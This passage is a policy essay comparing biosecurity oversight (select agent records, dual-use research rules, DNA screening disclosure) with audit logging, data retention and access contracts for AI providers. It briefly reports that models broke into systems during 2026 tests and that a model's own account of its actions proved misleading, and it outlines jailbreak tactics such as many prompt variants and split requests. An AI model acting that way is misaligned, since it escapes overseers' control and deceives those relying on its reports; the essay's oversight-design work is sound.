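It makes sense to release results in stages. The evaluator first tells anyone harmed and anyone who can fix the problem. Anthropic told Irregular and began notifying the affected organisations three days after identifying the first three incidents, and published its account three days later. Once a fix is in place, the evaluator can publish the methods and overall scores, and offer the sensitive details to researchers who show they need them.

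### How Wittmann and colleagues released their study

The best example of staged release comes from biology. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examined whether AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past DNA screening software.

Researchers used open-source AI tools to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. The work took place entirely on computers, so nobody made a toxin. Some of the systems couldn't reliably detect the variants, and thousands got through.

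The researchers then worked with the software developers to fix the problem. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the updated systems caught an average of 97% of the variants that a computer predicted were most likely to keep working like the original protein. That is a big improvement, but the figure doesn't cover the rest of the 75,000 variants.

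The remaining 3% could still matter to someone willing to try repeatedly. If each variant had an independent 3% chance of getting through, a person who ordered ten different ones would have about a 26% chance of getting at least one. The true figure is probably lower, since a system that catches one variant of a protein is likely to catch similar ones, and a supplier might notice ten strange orders. A variant that passes the software may also be useless, as Ikonomova and colleagues found when they made redesigned versions of harmless proteins.

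Other evaluators should copy this order of events. *The Paraphrase Project* records that Wittmann and Horvitz wrote their first report on the problem in October 2023. The team then worked confidentially with the people who ran the screening, and the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, after the developers had deployed the fixes. Two years is a long time to keep a weakness secret, but several companies had to update their software, and an early announcement would have told attackers about an unfixed gap.

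Publication created another problem. Other scientists needed the variants and the code to check the study, but these would also help someone evade the software. Microsoft gave the material to IBBIS, the international biosecurity organisation, instead of posting it online or keeping it in-house. Horvitz (2025), Microsoft's chief scientific officer, explains the arrangement in *When AI Meets Biology*. IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers by how much harm they could do. Researchers apply to IBBIS for access, experts review who they are and why they need the material, and those approved sign an agreement on its use. IBBIS can open up material that is no longer dangerous, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

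Having an outside body decide who gets access is slower than posting a file, and honest researchers will sometimes have to wait or be wrongly refused. But it is fairer than letting the original team decide, since scientists have a reason to turn away their critics. AI companies have an even stronger reason, so an outside body would be a good choice to hold their collections of attacks too.

This approach works less well for test results that no update can make less dangerous. Wittmann and colleagues could make their data less dangerous by improving the screening software. If an evaluator gets a model without refusals to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the provider can block the question the next day, but the explanation will be just as useful to anyone who already has a copy. The evaluator should record the score and delete the answer once the reviewers have finished with it.

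## Keeping records that can be audited

Anthropic could find the January break-in only because it had kept its transcripts. Any organisation that grants access to dangerous content needs an audit trail, a set of records that lets an outsider reconstruct who did what, when and with whose approval. American laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens have kept such records for more than twenty years.

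### The Federal Select Agent Program

Two US agencies have run this programme together since 2003. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention covers threats to people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) covers threats to animals and plants. A laboratory that wants to keep anthrax must register the pathogen, the rooms, the people with access and the planned work. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, and the laboratory typically must renew it at least every three years.

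Each person also needs a security risk assessment, in which the FBI searches electronic records for anything that legally bars the applicant, such as a serious conviction or unlawful drug use. The assessment has the same weakness as any background check, so the programme also tracks what approved people do.

The regulations require an inventory that shows who took a stored sample out, when it went back and what they used it for. The laboratory logs everyone who enters the restricted area and keeps these records for three years. It needs permission to transfer a sample, and it must report any theft, loss or release immediately. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 gives these figures:

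| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations at the end of the year | 230 |
| People approved for access at the end of the year | 8,902 |
| Approvals granted, including renewals | 4,210 |
| People the FBI identified as barred | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Approved changes to registrations that needed review | 960 |
| Reports of theft | 0 |
| Reports of loss | 9 |
| Reports of release | 273 |

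The 273 releases are less alarming than the term suggests, because it covers accidents such as a needle prick or a spill outside a safety cabinet. None of them made anyone ill. Laboratories outside the programme reported 190 of the releases. Some of these laboratories handle patients' samples and find out only later what the samples contained.

AI companies can learn more from the losses. Eight of the nine were record-keeping problems, such as a sample that somebody had used or destroyed without updating the inventory, and the laboratory recovered the ninth. The programme notified the FBI of all nine. Careless record-keeping can therefore put honest people under investigation, as well as make misconduct harder to detect.

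Of the 960 approved changes, 551 modified the description of someone's work. Research changes, so the purpose a scientist wrote down at registration soon goes out of date. The same will happen to the recorded purpose of an AI red team that gets new clients every month.

The programme also has a national database that lists every registered laboratory, what it holds and who has access. AI providers have no equivalent, so someone who loses access at one company can apply to another the next day. A shared register would help, but it would also show thieves which accounts are most worth stealing.

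### What the inspectors miss

In 2017 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the programme for never formally assessing which laboratory activities were the riskiest. Inspectors might therefore not be focusing on those activities. Experts and laboratory staff complained that inspectors spent a lot of time counting vials. Counting is weak protection against theft, because someone can take a drop from a vial and grow more without changing the count. The auditors also questioned the programme's independence, because its parent agencies have their own laboratories.

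Audits also depend on the records being true. In 2015 the US Army discovered that its Dugway laboratory in Utah had been shipping live anthrax for about a decade. Staff believed they had killed the spores and recorded the samples as inactivated, so an inspector who only compared documents would have found nothing wrong. Auditors need to check some entries against the physical material, in this case by trying to grow anthrax from a sample.

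The government has tried to improve the inspections. A rule it proposed in January 2024 (GovInfo) would write annual internal inspections into the regulations and clarify record-keeping duties. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) also publishes how quickly inspectors send their reports. APHIS's *Publication of the 2025 FSAP Inspection Report Processing Annual Summary* gives an average of 19 days to issue a final report, in a year when the parent departments went without funding for part of the autumn. Inspectors found two problems that needed immediate action.

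The programme compiles these figures itself, and they measure speed. It suspended or revoked no registrations in 2024, and it treats the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. That may well be right, but the number would also be small if inspectors missed many problems. A second team could reinspect a random sample of laboratories and count the problems the first team missed.

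### What an AI audit trail should contain

The table shows a record for one request from a bank's in-house red team.

| Field | Example entry | Question it answers after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Tester 14, through sub-agent 3, at 14:02 on Thursday | Who or what made the request, and when? |
| Role and tier | In-house red team, Red Team Access | Did this person have permission for such requests? |
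| Authorised purpose | Test of the login page, approved by the head of security, ends Friday at 18:00 | Was this task part of the approved work? |
| Model version | The exact model and the version of its safeguards | Who else has a system that could do the same thing? |
| Request and output | A reference to encrypted text in a separate store | What did the model write or do? |
| Classifier decisions | Score of 0.83 for cyberattack, allowed because of the tier | Did the safeguards notice? |
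| Human overrides | A reviewer cleared the flag because it matched the approved test | Who let it through, and why? |
| Changes to permissions | An administrator added Tester 14 on Monday | How did this person get access? |

Suppose a criminal uses the bank's exploit against a second bank on Sunday. The investigators find that Tester 14's credential requested a new version of the exploit at 3:00 on Saturday morning, after the approved test had ended. The permission records show that an administrator's account raised the tester's limits at 2:50. The administrator was on a plane at the time, so a thief probably took over that account first. With only the prompts and the tester's name, the investigators might have wrongly accused Tester 14.

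No single organisation normally has all eight fields. The provider knows the model version and the classifier scores, but it may see only that a request came from an approved workspace. The bank knows which employee sent the request and what the head of security had approved. Each request should carry a number that appears in both sets of records, so investigators can match them.

An AI sub-agent's record should also name the agent that started it, so that somebody can trace the chain back to a person. The log should include each agent's actions, such as the commands it ran and the addresses it contacted. A system outside the model should record these actions, because a model's own account can be misleading, as Anthropic found after its break-ins.

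A log of every request can also become too detailed to use. The fields that identify people, permissions and decisions are small and easy to search, so a company can keep them for years. The full text of the requests is bulky and sensitive, so it belongs in a separate store with fewer readers and an earlier deletion date.

### Making changes visible

A dishonest administrator could erase the ten-to-three entry. To make this detectable, the company can chain its records together with ordinary hashes, which change if anyone alters the file. For record *r*<sub>n</sub>, the system calculates

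*h*<sub>n</sub> = H(*h*<sub>n−1</sub>, *r*<sub>n</sub>)

where H is the hash function and *h*<sub>n−1</sub> is the hash from the record before. If somebody edits record 500, hash 500 changes, and so does every hash after it.

Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate all the hashes, so the company has to give the latest one to an outsider at regular intervals, perhaps every hour. The outsider learns nothing about the log's contents from the hash, but can later use it to prove that the company rewrote earlier entries, if it did. A log like this is tamper-evident, which means people can still alter it, but doing so leaves a mismatch.

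The chain doesn't show that an entry was true when it was logged, as the Dugway case illustrates, or reveal an event that nobody logged. An auditor can catch some omissions by comparing independent counts. If the provider billed the bank for 12,400 requests and the bank's log has 12,150, somebody should explain the other 250.

Reviewers' access to logs should itself be logged. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that only a small set of approved reviewers can read retained business conversations, for example after an automated system flags them. Anthropic records each access in a log that it calls tamper-proof and that reviewers cannot suppress or modify. This protects customers from curious employees, though customers mostly have to trust Anthropic's account of it. Eligible organisations can add audit logs that let them see the access themselves.

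### When the log itself is dangerous

A complete log, like a test transcript, can contain dangerous answers. If a red team has tested a bank, its log also describes the bank's weaknesses in the order the team found them. Engineers often copy logs into debugging tools and backups without much thought, so this material can move from a guarded system to an ordinary one.

If the chain uses hashes of the text instead of the text itself, the company can destroy a dangerous answer and still have an unbroken record that it existed. The entry contains the hash, the score, the category and the name of the person who approved the deletion. If a copy turns up later, investigators can hash it and confirm where it came from. This works only for an exact copy, since changing even a comma changes the hash.

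If a hashed request is short, such as "yes" or a customer's name, someone can recover it by hashing a list of likely texts and seeing which one matches. Including a secret key in the hash calculation prevents this, as long as the key is stored separately from the log.

Child sexual abuse images can't go into an ordinary log. A moderation system should record which hash list a file matched, the classifier's score and the decision, and staff should send the image only through the company's legal reporting route. US law requires providers to report apparent abuse material and to preserve the contents of each report for a year. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company therefore keeps flagged images for manual review, even when it has agreed to store nothing else for a customer. The exception is sensible, but a customer that promises its users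 complete deletion needs to know about it.

### Thirty days of prompts

Many businesses, such as law firms with privileged documents and hospitals with patients' records, don't want their AI provider to keep their data. They often use zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider doesn't store a customer's prompts and outputs.

Anthropic restricted this option on June 9, 2026. It now keeps prompts and outputs from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models as Fable and Mythos versions 5 to 5.2. Anthropic then deletes the data automatically, unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping it. Customers can still use older models without retention.

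Anthropic requires data logs because some attacks are visible only across many requests. One jailbreaking method sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one works, and each version might look like a clumsy but innocent question. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, then asks in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. Anthropic expected its requirement to be unpopular and thought it could lose business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

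Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program goes further and requires retention for everyone enrolled, including on Opus and Sonnet models outside the 30-day rule. This is reasonable, since the company has relaxed its safeguards for these users and needs some other way to notice misuse. An organisation that already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme without retention, but only for internal work, so a firm that sells a security product built on Claude has to leave retention on.

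The rule has an odd result on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme requires by default, so for now Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers with a retention exemption, whose prompts it doesn't keep. A small testing firm without an exemption can't join through Bedrock, even if it is willing to let Anthropic read its flagged prompts. The firm can apply through another platform, so the practical harm is limited.

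Keeping logs for 30 days is probably enough to catch an attacker who tries hundreds of prompts in an afternoon. But a patient attacker could spread a project over a year, and a 30-day log would not have covered Anthropic's January break-in. Keeping everyone's full text for a year would expose a lot of innocent material to theft. It would be better to delete unflagged text after a month but keep the small fields for approved users for three years, as pathogen laboratories do with their records. An investigator could then still see who was working on what after the text was deleted.

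### Storage that the customer controls

Both companies are now trying to monitor customers' prompts without storing them themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the data in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software analyses a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. It sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, many of which operate under strict rules about who may see their information.

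The system is rolling out in phases this autumn. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal business. The real-time classifiers still check every request, but nobody at Anthropic can later review what some large customers do with the most capable public model during this period.

OpenAI calls its version Private Safety Processing. It too can analyse related requests in storage that the customer controls. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff can't read even flagged content unless the customer chooses to share it, for instance to appeal.

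OpenAI's developer documentation sets out several other arrangements, and the table compares them with Anthropic's.

| Arrangement | Where the prompts and outputs are | Who can review flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Fable and Mythos | With Anthropic or the cloud platform, for at least 30 days | A small group of approved reviewers |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | The customer's staff |
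| OpenAI's default for developers | With OpenAI, for up to 30 days in most cases | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | With OpenAI, encrypted | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI, but only what its classifiers flag | OpenAI |

OpenAI can impose either of the last two on a customer that had zero retention. It may use Safety Retention if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must tell the customer in writing beforehand. This is fair to a hospital with duties to its patients, but it also warns a customer who is misusing the service.

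Customer-controlled storage works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals a bank's credential, the bank knows which employees were on holiday and can act faster than any provider. But if the customer is the attacker, such as a fake testing firm, it would receive the alert about its own attack and could then delete the evidence. OpenAI's design is safer in that case because the company at least learns that something serious happened. A provider could also keep the latest hash of the customer's log, which would let it prove that the customer had deleted an entry.

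Customers also have to trust the privacy half of the promise, because automated systems still read the text. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that the technical details were not public. OpenAI's documentation now refers to a technical white paper, which experts can examine, but an independent audit of the running system would be more convincing.

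Moderation teams should check whether the service they use keeps logs. OpenAI keeps no abuse-monitoring logs for its dedicated moderation service, so a platform that relies on it has to keep its own record of each label and who acted on it.

### Reviewing a million sessions

Records are of little use if reviewers can't find the misuse in them. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 sessions in a month, 100 of which are misuse, and a detector catches 95% of the misuse but wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else. It flags 95 sessions of misuse and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so only about 2% of the flags are correct. At ten minutes per flag, reviewers would spend about 850 hours checking them.

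Catching more misuse would barely change this, because a detector that caught all 100 cases would still produce about 5,000 false alarms. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would make about 16% of the flags real. For approved penetration testers, however, the false-alarm rate could easily be higher, because their honest work looks like an attack. At a rate of 5%, only about one flag in 530 would be real. A provider therefore shouldn't suspend a tester because of one flag, and a customer that reviews its own flags should expect nearly all of them to be false.

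Keeping records helps because the provider can look at each user's sessions together instead of one at a time. Suppose the million sessions come from 200,000 users with five sessions each, and 20 of these users misuse all five. If the provider investigates everyone with at least one flag, it will investigate about 4,950 honest users to find the 20. If it waits for a second flag, which requires a record of the first, it will investigate about 50 honest users and still find practically all 20, so about 29% of its investigations will uncover misuse.

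That calculation assumes false alarms are independent, which they won't be for a tester who writes exploits every day. The provider or employer can clear many of these alarms by comparing the flagged session with the authorised purpose in the log.

The detector in the example also misses five cases a month on average. Random review might find some of them, but reading more flags won't. If *k* sessions are misuse and a reviewer reads a random share *s* of all sessions, the chance of reading at least one bad session is about 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If there are five cases and the reviewer reads a quarter of the sessions, this is 1 − 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or about 76%. If the reviewer recognises misuse only 80% of the time, the chance of finding at least one case falls to about 67%.

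A quarter of the unflagged sessions is nearly 250,000, more than any team could read. If the provider reviewed 1%, it would have only about a 5% chance of reading at least one of the five. Random review is much more practical in a small, high-risk tier. If a team runs 400 sessions a month and five are misuse, an outsider who reads 100 of them has a 76% chance of reading at least one of the five, by the same formula. The outsider should choose the session numbers after receiving that month's final hash, so that the team can't alter the records of the chosen sessions before the review.

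### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit logging rules, but they don't apply yet. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 26, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires deployers to keep any of these logs that they control for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period.

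These duties were due to start in August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending regulation that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems the Act classifies as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the whole group of requirements for these systems. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2028.

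Even then, most systems that work with dangerous content will probably fall outside the rules, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include content moderation, red-teaming or model evaluation as such. A system that the police use to assess evidence could be covered, and if it is, a log that the provider keeps for only 30 days won't meet the deployer's duty to keep logs for six months.

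The same amendments strengthened enforcement by giving the European Union's AI Office power to enter a company's premises in the EU, question staff and copy records. The office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and AI systems built into the largest online platforms, which should include many moderation systems. These powers are much more useful if the company has kept records.

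According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, an EU ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material took effect on December 2, 2026. A provider accused of violating the ban will want records of the tests and safeguards it used, but not of any images. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users why they removed a post and whether software made the decision, which is hard to do without a log.

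In the United States, the clearest federal duty for AI providers is to report child sexual abuse material. How long a provider keeps ordinary prompts depends mostly on its contracts and policies, so it can shorten the period when a large customer objects. A pathogen laboratory can't do this, because regulations require it to keep records for three years. A similar minimum for the small fields in an AI audit trail would cost little and would stop providers from competing for customers by keeping fewer records.

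## Assigning responsibility to institutions

Good records help investigators after something has gone wrong, but someone also needs to be responsible for stopping it while it is happening. In American biology, government policy gives such duties to named scientists, committees and officials. AI companies mostly rely on contracts, which put nearly all of the duties on the customer.

### US policy from 2012 to 2024

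The US government issued its first policy on reviewing dual-use biology in March 2012, a few months after news that two laboratories had made a bird flu virus that spread between ferrets. Funding agencies had to check their projects for seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions a similar job. In 2017 the White House added guidance on extra review before funding experiments that might create a virus capable of causing a pandemic.

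A 2024 policy merged these rules. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) describes its two categories, dual-use research of concern and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy would require special review for more studies, though *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2024) notes that the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky work.

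The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, already required much of what looks new in 2026. Under its version of the 2024 policy, scientists had to assess their own projects, and institutions doing covered work needed a review committee and a named contact.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed the executive order that also put the DNA screening framework in doubt. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but they took more than fourteen months.

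### The July 2026 policy

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026), bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen or toxin new or stronger harmful properties. The ban covers research that meets two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, infect new hosts or resist a vaccine. It must also be capable of seriously harming society, for example by overwhelming hospitals or releasing an information hazard (true information whose spread could enable harm).

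A separate category covers research that could potentially produce one of these outcomes. A laboratory that tests a new drug on a flu virus, for instance, may end up with a resistant virus without wanting one. Agencies can fund such work after the following steps:

1. The principal investigator, the scientist in charge, decides whether the project meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing.
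2. If it might, the investigator and the institution's review committee write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits before applying.
3. A designated contact at the institution certifies that the application is accurate.
4. If an agency is considering funding the project, the investigator and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it stays on the right side of the ban.
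5. A single federal review body makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days, and the agency decides.

The institution's committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise, none of whom may have a conflict of interest in the research they review. The government encourages institutions to include local residents but doesn't require it. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), which predates the July policy, draws the committee from the university's biosafety committee but excludes that committee's community members. Excluding them makes sensitive details easier to protect, but it removes the people with the least to gain from the university winning grants.

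The federal body will bring together officials and specialists in fields from clinical medicine to law enforcement, and publish a report every year. In a public health emergency, or when national security is at stake, it can review a project within 30 days. Its official name includes the phrase "independent third-party", which overstates its independence, since the funding agencies set it up and make the final decision.

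Responsibility continues after funding begins. The committee checks at least once a year that the investigator is following the plan. If the work may have crossed into the banned category, the investigator must stop immediately and tell the institution's contact, the committee and the agency within 24 hours. An investigator or institution that fails to recognise and report this, whether through an honest mistake or concealment, can lose its current funding and up to five years of federal life-sciences funding.

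Agencies should also state in each grant that compliance is material to their decision to pay. This wording makes the False Claims Act apply, under which someone who lies to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss.

The most important errors are negative attestations that should have been positive, because a project that everyone believes is harmless skips the later steps. Agencies must review the attestations on proposals they may fund, and the federal body may audit up to 25% of the negative ones each year, though it could end up auditing very few. If there were 20,000 negative attestations a year, auditing a quarter of them at two hours each would take 10,000 hours, the work of about six full-time staff, so cost would not be a good reason to audit far fewer.

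### Research done entirely on a computer

The ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. Scientists can still build biological AI models and use them to design new organisms. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the organism in a laboratory. They would not have covered Wittmann and colleagues' computer-only study of redesigned toxins.

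This is a sensible place to draw the line for most work, since a design can't infect anyone and a broader ban would catch a lot of ordinary protein research. But someone with no federal funding could copy a design and make it elsewhere. The policy counts information hazards as a possible harm, yet oddly it has no review for the research most likely to produce only information. For now, the White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology (Nextgov, *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026), but monitoring gives nobody the duty to stop a project.

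### Scientists' objections and a slow start

Lipsitch liked this policy less than the last one. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes him saying the ways officials could implement it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Another scientist thought it was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious diseases.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the banned categories were too broad and that shutting down the work would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should instead fund safe facilities and training. The experts in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz,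 2026) shared this concern about preparedness. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, defended the policy in *The Wall Street Journal*, arguing that some research is too risky to pursue at all.

The critics are right about the breadth. Scientists routinely adapt human viruses to mice to test vaccines. This alters the range of hosts a virus can infect, which is one of the seven outcomes. Whether such a project is banned then depends entirely on the second condition, a judgement about harm to society. Careful committees could easily disagree on this, which was less of a problem with the older lists of pathogens.

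Some of the drafting is also careless. One passage gives agencies 120 days to publish guidance and another gives them 180. CITI Program points out that it is unclear whether every institution with federal life-sciences funding needs a review committee or only those whose research might be dangerous.

The government was due to set up the federal body by October 18, 2026, and agencies were due to issue their guidance by November 17. Institutions have until January 16, 2027. NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept flagged projects on hold until the agency had written its own requirements. NIH doesn't appear to have published them by early December. FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter for biologists, dates the pause to June 2025, so some projects may have been waiting about seventeen months.

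Privately funded laboratories are mostly exempt from the federal rules on gain-of-function research, a gap that NTI also criticized in DNA screening. An institution that receives federal funding must report its privately funded gain-of-function work every year, but a company without federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Banning the work nationwide would take an act of Congress.

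### Biosafety committees

The new review committees are separate from institutional biosafety committees, which many universities have had for decades. A biosafety committee asks whether a laboratory can do an experiment without infecting its staff or people nearby. It may approve the ventilation and protective clothing for a project without considering whether someone could misuse the results.

The June 2026 minutes of NIH's own committee list clinicians, specialists in genetic techniques, a biosafety officer and a member with no other tie to NIH (NIH, 2026). Since June 2025, according to FASEB, NIH has also posted the membership of every active committee registered with it.

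In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the nearly 50-year-old rules behind these committees. NIH (2026) compares the two sets of rules, and the table gives the main changes.

| Subject | Current rules | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material | Laboratory work with biohazards that could harm people, including natural pathogens |
| Institution's commitment | Register the committee and update NIH every year | Sign an assurance that NIH approves for four years |
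| Low-risk projects | No delegated review | One member or a small group can approve certain kinds |
| Accidents | Report significant ones to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures immediately | Report the more serious ones to NIH, and post every report on a public website |
| Records | Any format | Standard templates for minutes and incident reports |

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes rules that would cover all biohazard research at any institution that receives NIH money, no matter who pays for the project. The comment period closed on October 19, and the rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

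Delegated review is probably the best of these ideas, because a committee that spends its meeting on well-understood cell lines has less time for the one project that could start an outbreak. Publishing every accident report is riskier. It would let outsiders compare laboratories, but it could also penalise those that report honestly.

### Do the committees work?

There seems to be little direct evidence that local review prevents accidents or misuse. Gillum and Vogel (2022) pointed out that the United States had no standard definition of a biosafety officer and no standard procedure for internal biosafety review. Two universities could each claim to have reviewed an experiment and mean different things by "reviewed". Gillum and Vogel also complained that the government reacted to each controversial experiment without learning systematically from the earlier ones.

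A team in Boston combined parts of two strains of the COVID-19 virus. The university said that its biosafety committee had approved the work, but a federal agency that had helped to fund the laboratory first learned of it from news reports. The committee may well have judged the safety precautions correctly, but its local approval didn't give the funder the information it wanted.

Researchers could get better evidence fairly cheaply by sending the same ten fictional proposals to 50 committees, with a serious problem hidden in some of the proposals, and counting how many committees found each problem. NIH's standard minutes would also make it easier to compare decisions on real projects. Until such evidence exists, AI companies have good reason to copy the committees' clear division of duties, but shouldn't assume that adding a committee makes a project safe.

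### What AI customers promise

An organisation that wants OpenAI's help with sensitive biology signs an addendum to its contract. The organisation guarantees that its application is true and must tell OpenAI when anything in it changes. A false statement is a material breach of the whole contract. The organisation may use the relaxed safeguards only for the research described in its approved application, and its managers must have authorised that research.

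The addendum also asks the customer to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats and a named person who oversees the access. The customer has 24 hours to notify OpenAI of suspected misuse, unauthorised access or any violation of the terms. This is stricter in one way than the July policy, because the deadline applies to a stolen password even if nobody has done anything dangerous with it.

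Anthropic requires a security firm that wants to use Claude on behalf of clients to name a company officer who signs off on the service. This small requirement is useful because an executive's signature makes it harder for the company to blame a junior tester. The firm can lose its place in the programme if it starts serving clients without approval.

| Duty | US biology policy | OpenAI's biology access | Anthropic's cybersecurity access |
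|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth about the work | The investigator attests and the institution certifies | The customer guarantees its application | The customer describes its work and attests to security controls |
| Review it inside the institution | A committee of at least five for potentially dangerous work | The institution authorises the research | For in-house red teams, someone with authority over the systems approves each test |
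| Review it outside | A federal body advises the funding agency | OpenAI | Anthropic, jointly with the US government for the highest tier |
| Raise the alarm | Tell the agency within 24 hours | Tell OpenAI within 24 hours | Anthropic monitors the data it retains |
| Accept a penalty | Up to five years without federal life-sciences funding | Suspension without a refund, plus indemnity | Narrower access or none |

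Indemnity means the customer covers certain of OpenAI's losses. Suppose a visitor at a small research institute violates the terms by using the institute's approved account for an attack, and the victim wins $5 million from OpenAI. The institute owes OpenAI the $5 million and reasonable legal fees. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to agree to indemnity.

The clause gives the institute a strong reason to watch its visitors, but its promise to pay is worth least in the disasters that the safeguards exist to prevent. An institute with $1 million can't pay $5 million, and no laboratory could pay for a pandemic.

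### What the contracts leave out

Apart from the government's part in Anthropic's highest tier, the provider writes the rules, sells access and decides who has broken the rules. Each of these makes sense separately, but the combination leaves customers and the public with nobody else to turn to.

Anthropic's government review is the closest thing to an outside check before approval. It would be a better check if Anthropic published which agency takes part, what the agency looks for, and who decides if Anthropic and the agency disagree. Governments are independent of Anthropic, but they aren't neutral, because they have their own interests in offensive hacking tools.

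Appeals are even weaker. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion and change the terms by posting a new version. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies, and it also decides what counts as a violation. Applicants whom Anthropic refuses can reapply only to Anthropic.

If a classifier mistakes a vaccine company's work for weapons research and OpenAI suspends the company mid-project, the company should get a reason within two days and a decision from somebody who wasn't involved in the suspension. If it is still suspended after a month, an outside panel should hear the case. Access can stay suspended in the meantime, since a wrongful delay is usually easier to repair than a leak. The July policy has no appeal for scientists either, and AI companies would do well not to copy that.

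Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many organisations it approves, refuses or removes. The federal biology body will have to report its recommendations every year, without the sensitive details, and providers could do the same at almost no cost.

The biggest difference is who can be punished. Under the July policy, as under the DNA screening policy, a university can lose its funding because one of its scientists broke the rules. If an AI provider approves a fake testing firm, the contract gives the provider remedies against the firm but gives none to the firm's victims, who would have to sue.

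### Frontier AI laws

Some laws now put duties on providers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

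The law requires a developer that loses control of a model to report it as a loss-of-control incident only if somebody dies or is injured, so the break-ins during the 2026 tests probably didn't count. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since the law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million a year.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

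These laws contain little about whom a provider should approve for trusted access. But if a company describes its vetting in the framework it publishes under the California law, the state can penalise it for not vetting as described. This gives companies a slightly perverse incentive to describe their vetting vaguely, so a legally required minimum standard would be better.

### Review boards, licences and certificates

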